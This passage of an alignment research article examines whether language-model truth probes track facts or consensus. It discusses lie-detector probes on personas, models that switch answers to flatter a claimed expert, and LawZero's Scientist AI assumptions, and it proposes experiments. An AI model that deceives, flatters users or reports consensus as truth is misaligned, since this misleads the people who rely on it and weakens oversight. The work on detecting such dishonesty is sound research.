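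One paper concludes that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the data worked on all of it.

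The success with fiction is a difficulty for the view that these directions track what is true. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the novel, but it never happened. Agreement among people who write about the book supports the statement. A testimony model could represent it as a fact about the novel, so the result does not rule out a testimony model, but a consensus model would produce the same result without having to distinguish facts about the novel from facts about the world.

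### Whose answer the probe reads

Role-play separates what an author would say from what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models imitate historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements the person would have rejected. They scaled probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

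Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play a person raised the probes' score for that person's false beliefs by only 0.05. The probes can detect larger changes, since training that made a model broadly malicious raised their score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The small change from playing a person counts against the idea that a truth direction simply follows the author the network is imitating.

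The persona did affect the scores, though. For all 15 historical personas, prompting lowered the scores of falsehoods the person would have believed by less than it lowered the scores of falsehoods the person would have rejected. After the role-play training, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. Perhaps these claims are less blatantly false than the ones that set the scale. A direction that tracks what people say would also give them intermediate scores, because many people once asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

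von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on answers by personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona, but then the instructions at the start of the prompt already gave the label away. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona's instructions. A probe that reads the network's state after the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

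Many of the probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were a wrong number in square brackets and the right number in round ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception performed so badly on other tests that its success here means little.

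Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that obeying those instructions conflicted with telling the truth. The probe scored 0.976 with both answers under the persona's instructions. It scored 1.000 when the prompt gave the persona a false private belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. The network therefore holds information beyond the current character's opinion that a plain imitator of that character would not need.

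The target was still the assistant's usual answer. The researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the assistant, the facts and, presumably, most reliable authors agreed on the remaining questions. The discarded questions are the ones that could show which of these the probe follows, especially those where evidence in the training text contradicts the usual answer.

### Switching the suspected fact

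A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the information and watch the predictions. The invented towns are well suited to this, because the experimenter knows each source's reliability:

1. Choose towns that the sources under test never covered, but for which other evidence clearly indicates that there is no lead.
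2. Record the probability of "yes" under each source's name.
3. Replace the state's value along the suspected direction with its typical value for towns that do have lead, and leave the rest of the state alone.
4. Record the probabilities again.

If the direction carries a variable that all sources share, the log odds of "yes" should change by 2 ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) for a source with reliability *r*. That is +5.89 at 95%, +0.81 at 60% and −1.69 at 30%. A direction that only makes the word "yes" more likely would add about the same amount for every source. The last column below assumes it adds 2.

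| Source's reliability | "Yes" if the direction carries a shared variable | "Yes" if the direction only promotes the word |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% → 95% | 5% → 28% |
| 60% | 40% → 60% | 40% → 83% |
| 30% | 70% → 30% | 70% → 95% |

The rumour site is the most informative source here because its answer should move in the opposite direction. Asking whether the water is clean is a second check, because it should reverse every change.

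A direct imitator has no shared variable to switch. A probe might still find a direction that correlates with lead, but changing it should affect one source's predictions or none, rather than all sources' predictions in proportion to their records. In an imitator with personas, the variable to switch is who is writing. Switching it under the survey's name might raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to the rumour site's 70%, but the rumour site's own answer would not change.

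A consensus model and a testimony model both predict the middle column exactly, so the experimenter also has to watch the predicted laboratory results. Suppose again that popular belief is right in 70% of towns and a source repeats it 90% of the time. If half the towns have lead and the laboratory is right 99% of the time, the predictions are:

| What the switched variable stands for | Source says "yes" | Laboratory finds lead |
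|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 10% → 90% | 30% → 70% |
| The lead itself | 34% → 66% | 1% → 99% |

A network might store a source's belief and the fact as separate variables. Switching only the fact could then leave the source's answer unchanged, because that answer depends only on the belief, but the probability of the laboratory result should still move from 1% to 99%. The experimenter can also run the test in reverse by adding a laboratory report to the prompt and checking whether the fact variable changes to match it when every source disagrees.

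A positive result could mislead if the experimenter used a general truth direction, which marks a statement or a context as true, instead of a fact variable, which holds the answer to one question. In a town with clean water, pushing the network towards "true" might lower the rumour site's "yes" from 70%, just as switching the fact would. But the push would do this by making the site more accurate, so the survey's "yes" would stay near 5%, whereas switching the fact would raise it to 95%. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability of correct answers, but for this reason their result isn't evidence of a fact variable. A large enough push can also produce states that never occur in normal use, so step 3 uses a value from real towns.

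The network's estimate of a source's reliability may also be wrong. If it models the rumour site as right half the time, changing its fact variable won't change its prediction of the site's answer. The experimenter should first use the network's predictions for other towns to estimate the reliability it assigns to each source, then compare the changes in its predictions with those estimates.

An intervention that changes no prediction is weak evidence too, because a network may hold several copies of a variable or use a different direction from the one the probe found. Ying and colleagues found something similar when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, without naming sources. Directions specific to one kind of data raised the log odds of the right answer against a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general truth direction lowered them by 0.07. Both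 changes are tiny beside the 5.89 that the survey requires, although their size depends on how strongly the experimenter steers the model.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general truth direction may be a blend of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect the network's answers. An experimenter should therefore look for a variable that concerns lead in water before looking for one that covers truth in general.

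## What Scientist AI assumes about facts and claims

The searches described so far look for a fact variable in networks that nobody designed to have one. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal, propose building a system that has one by design. The system, Scientist AI, would be built around a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05.

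The proposal is mainly meant to prevent an AI system from acquiring its own goals, but it depends on the Predictor answering questions about the world rather than about what people write. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad prior over causal explanations on the training data. The prior might, for example, favour short explanations. Whether the posterior describes facts or only a consensus depends on what its variables come to represent.

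### Rewriting the training text

A process called *contextualisation* turns every piece of training text into one of two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, and where and when. A record in *factual syntax* is an outright statement. Bengio and colleagues reserve factual syntax for direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements, and for hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. Everything else becomes a communication act, including published scientific theories. When the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the record is true because it includes only the fact that the society wrote this in 2025.

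*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) illustrates the benefit of contextualised text with an imagined internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the sentence. A model trained on contextualised text would learn more from each copy about the people who make the claim, without necessarily coming to treat the claim as true. This works only if the model also learns that the copies are not independent evidence.

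Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and they leave some doubt about what counts as verified. Their example of factual syntax is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but experts inferred them from many measurements. If contextualisation accepts such conclusions because experts agree on them, some of its verified facts are really assertions.

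### Every claim brings in a fact

A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could explain a record, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. Under Requirement 4.6, whenever a communication act asserts a claim *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among its proposals. It can add others, such as the author's intentions. If "*x* is true" is the only hidden statement, the probability of the record is:

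P(A wrote *x*) = P(*x*) × P(A wrote *x* | *x*) + P(not *x*) × P(A wrote *x* | not *x*)

This is the testimony model's formula for one source and no anchor. Suppose the Predictor gives *x* a probability of 0.5, and gives A a probability of writing *x* of 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The record then has a probability of 0.45. Since A did write *x*, training rewards any change that increases this number. The Predictor could give *x* a higher probability, or it could raise the 0.1, the probability that A would write *x* even if it were false. One record isn't enough to determine which change is right, so the Predictor has to rely on other records by A and by other authors.

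Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this forces the model to commit at every step to a probability that the claim is true, as well as to whether someone made it. The Predictor is therefore trained on factual syntax even for subjects where its data included no verified facts. But Requirement 4.6 determines only the variable's name and its place in the formula. Bengio and colleagues need two assumptions to conclude that the variable stands for the fact.

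### The two assumptions

Bengio and colleagues assume (Assumption 4.10) that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior "typically include latent factual variables" with a central role in explaining the data. They argue that facts usually come before claims in the causal order, because the world shapes what people believe and their beliefs shape what they write. They also argue that including facts compresses the data, since one fact can explain many authors' claims. Facts also constrain one another, whereas it can be true both that one author claimed something and that another denied it.

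However, compression can favour a popular belief over the fact. Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough. It defines factual variables as "non-communication-act properties of the world", which include what people in a town believe about their water. A model whose main variables stood for popular beliefs would therefore satisfy the assumption as worded.

The argument therefore depends mostly on Assumption 4.11. It states that, with enough contextualised data and computation, the Predictor will have "semantic coverage" of the statements of interest, meaning that it won't confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data justify doing so. Bengio and colleagues expect the structure of language to help factual syntax generalise from mathematics and science to subjects where almost every record is a communication act. They cite existing language models' skill with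 meaning, but add that this skill doesn't guarantee that a variable in factual syntax stands for what it should.

The Scientist AI paper calls these claims "empirical adequacy premises". They have not been proven to follow from the design, so researchers still have to validate them. The paper also says the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. People can ask about hidden variables in plain words, because the same language names both hidden and observed variables, but the network could still hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

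### The right name with the wrong meaning

A variable labelled "*x* is true" could come to mean "reliable sources say *x*", and the Predictor would then resemble the human simulator. Communication acts alone may not show which meaning the variable has, since both meanings can give those acts the same probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, which they call *semantic anchoring*. They rely on verified facts, shared language and consistency.

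In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that Scientist AI needs some verified facts for training. He considers the outputs of computer programs the most important source of them. These outputs are useful because nobody has ever made a claim about most of them. A Predictor that treated "true" as "reliable sources say so" would have no claims to rely on for those outputs, so it would have to learn what the program does.

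However, Bengio also said that the main purpose of the verified facts is to teach the Predictor the syntax for properties of the world, and that whether a theorem is true doesn't matter for questions about psychology. If so, the theorem shows the Predictor what a factual statement looks like, but it is not evidence about whether psychologists are right. The anchors in the invented towns were also evidence about whether the sources were right, because they measured the same water that the sources described.

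The argument from shared language is stronger. The words "the water contains lead" appear both in the factual statement and in the record that someone wrote it, so using one representation for both saves space. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden meaning to make the description longer, so it would have to explain the data better to make up for the added length. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state the exception "for tap water, 'true' means 'widely believed'". Under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, the explanation with the exception starts with about a millionth of the weight of the one without it. If both explain the text equally well, the ideal posterior gives the exception almost no weight.

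The Explainer can also propose "most people in this town believe the water contains lead" as a separate statement. A popular belief might be the best way to compress what the sources say, but the Predictor can represent it as something people believe, without changing what "true" means. This answers part of the worry that compression would favour a consensus model.

"True" could have the same wrong meaning on every subject, such as "careful people agree", with no exceptions to add to the description. Only verified facts that contradict careful people, or on which they have no opinion, count against that meaning, so the choice of verified facts matters a great deal. In the interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggested building a quick prototype, starting with facts that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was the plan, although he was responding to a longer proposal. Facts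 selected this way would almost never contradict the consensus, so a Predictor that treated agreement as truth would fit them nearly perfectly.

Consistency is a weaker safeguard. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's answers to stay coherent across paraphrases, translations, implications and contradictions, but a mistaken belief can be just as coherent as a true one, like the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments. Consistency helps more when answers about one subject also have to fit verified facts about something else. If verified blood tests show that children in a town have been exposed to lead, the answer that there is no lead in the water fits the tests only if the lead came from somewhere else.

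When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of the hidden variables could drift. He said he had arguments that it shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking the variables against the meanings an ordinary language model gives them. This could detect a variable that has come to mean something strange, but it would be less likely to detect one that means "careful people agree", because an ordinary language model may use "true" in the same way.

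### Subjects with no verified facts

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most interesting questions lie outside mathematics, computing and science, in areas where the data contain only communication acts. Suppose popular belief is right 70% of the time on subjects with verified facts, and three sources each repeat popular belief 90% of the time. All three answer "yes" to a question on a subject without verified facts. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "yes" is the popular belief is 99.9%. The probability that "yes" is true is only 70%, assuming popular belief is as reliable on this subject as on those with verified facts.

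More text from such sources can't raise the 70% or show whether popular belief is less reliable on this subject than on others. So verified facts from elsewhere may teach the Predictor what "true" means without giving it enough evidence to answer the question.

Bengio said that if the system generalised badly beyond mathematics and science, it would be underconfident, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. For a system meant to screen dangerous actions, he prefers this to the overconfidence of current models. A Predictor that answered 70% would fit his expectation, but one whose variable stood for popular belief would answer 99.9% and be wrong 30% of the time. We can therefore expect the system to err towards caution only if the variable already has the right meaning.

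Semantic coverage would reduce the error but not remove it. If the Predictor gave both meanings equal weight, it would answer about 85%, which is still too confident.

Bengio accepted that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories when they are not playing a believer, but said that they share biases that most people hold. He expects Scientist AI to be less prone to these biases because its explanations have to be coherent with everything else it has seen. That requirement makes the flat Earth easy to reject, since many measurements contradict it, but the Predictor would have much less evidence against a prejudice that nearly all authors share on a subject that nobody has measured.

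### Why the accuracy of today's models doesn't help

Language models already answer many factual questions correctly when they write as a trusted source, which may seem to support both assumptions. In the interview, Bengio agreed with Wiblin that current models probably represent the truth internally. He based this on an assumption about the world, that reasoning about its actual properties gives a strong advantage in prediction.

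In Scientist AI's terms, however, a prompt with an encyclopedia's name is a question about a communication act. Bengio said in his talk that the system would answer such a question much as an ordinary pretrained language model does. The two assumptions concern questions in factual syntax. High accuracy under a trusted name is therefore about equally likely whether the assumptions are true or false, so it is no evidence for them.

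Bengio and colleagues also intend to train the Predictor from scratch on contextualised text, so what current language models have learned from unlabelled text is at best indirect evidence of what the Predictor would learn. Current models' skill with language does support a modest part of Assumption 4.11, since it shows that a network can learn which statements paraphrase or contradict each other.

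### Withholding the verified facts

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their assumptions by inspecting the Explainer's proposals, comparing answers about a fact with answers about what someone wrote, and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. A Predictor that treated "true" as "widely agreed" could pass these tests, because the consensus answer also stays the same under translation and often differs from what a particular author wrote. Their suggestion to use factual syntax for kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as communication acts is more promising, but it can separate truth from consensus only where the consensus is wrong and the experimenter knows the right answers.

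Their paper reports no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluation of each component is under way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and to fine-tune larger existing ones. He said an early finding was that most of the open-weight models they tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, and he suspects that these models had overfitted the benchmarks. The drop in scores makes it harder to measure whether Scientist AI training reduces ability, but it isn't evidence about either assumption.

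The planned experiments would measure deceptive behaviour and general ability. A Predictor that sincerely reported the consensus as the truth might do well on both. An experimenter could test for this with another set of invented towns:

1. Create records about soil, air and tap water. Include laboratory results for soil and air in factual syntax, and make popular belief right in 70% of those cases.
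2. Make popular belief about tap water right in only 30% of towns. Withhold every laboratory result for the water, including any mention of one by an author.
3. For each question, add communication acts by three sources that each repeat popular belief 90% of the time.
4. Train one Predictor on these records alone. Train another with added verified records of each town's pipes and verified experiments on how pipes contaminate water. Together, these point to the right answer for 95% of towns, but no author draws the conclusion.
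5. Ask both Predictors, in factual syntax, whether each town's water contains lead. Then ask whether most people there believe that it does.

Suppose half the towns have lead in their water. In one town, all three sources say "yes", while the pipe records point to "no". The ideal answer depends on what the factual statement has come to mean:

| What "the water contains lead" stands for | Without pipe records | With pipe records |
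|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The lead itself | 70% | 2% |

Without the pipe records, even an ideal Predictor would favour the wrong answer in most towns, because it could not infer that popular belief is less accurate about water than about soil. The experimenter should therefore judge the first Predictor by whether it answers close to 70% or 99.9%, rather than by how often it is right.

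With the pipe records, the Predictor can discover the problem. The pipes agree with popular belief in only 32% of towns, whereas they would agree in 68% if popular belief were right 70% of the time. An ideal Predictor would therefore trust popular belief less in every town and also use the records of each town's own pipes. Suppose the second Predictor can do this reasoning but still gives nearly the same answer to the question about lead as to the question about belief. Then "true" has probably come to mean "believed". To check that the Predictor can do the reasoning, the experimenter could include some documents in which authors work out the answer for other towns from their pipes.

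Training from scratch matters even though the towns are invented, because an existing language model has already learned some notion of truth from ordinary text. If a fine-tuned version passed, the experimenter couldn't tell whether Scientist AI training was responsible. Repeating the test without Requirement 4.6 would show whether forcing "*x* is true" into every explanation affects the result.

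The experimenter could also vary how the verified facts are selected. In one version, the laboratory results for soil and air would include the 30% that contradict popular belief. In another, they would include only results that agree with popular belief, like a database of facts that nearly everyone accepts. If the Predictor passed in the first version and failed in the second, the choice of verified facts would help give "true" its meaning, and LawZero would need to include facts that most people get wrong among the verified ones.
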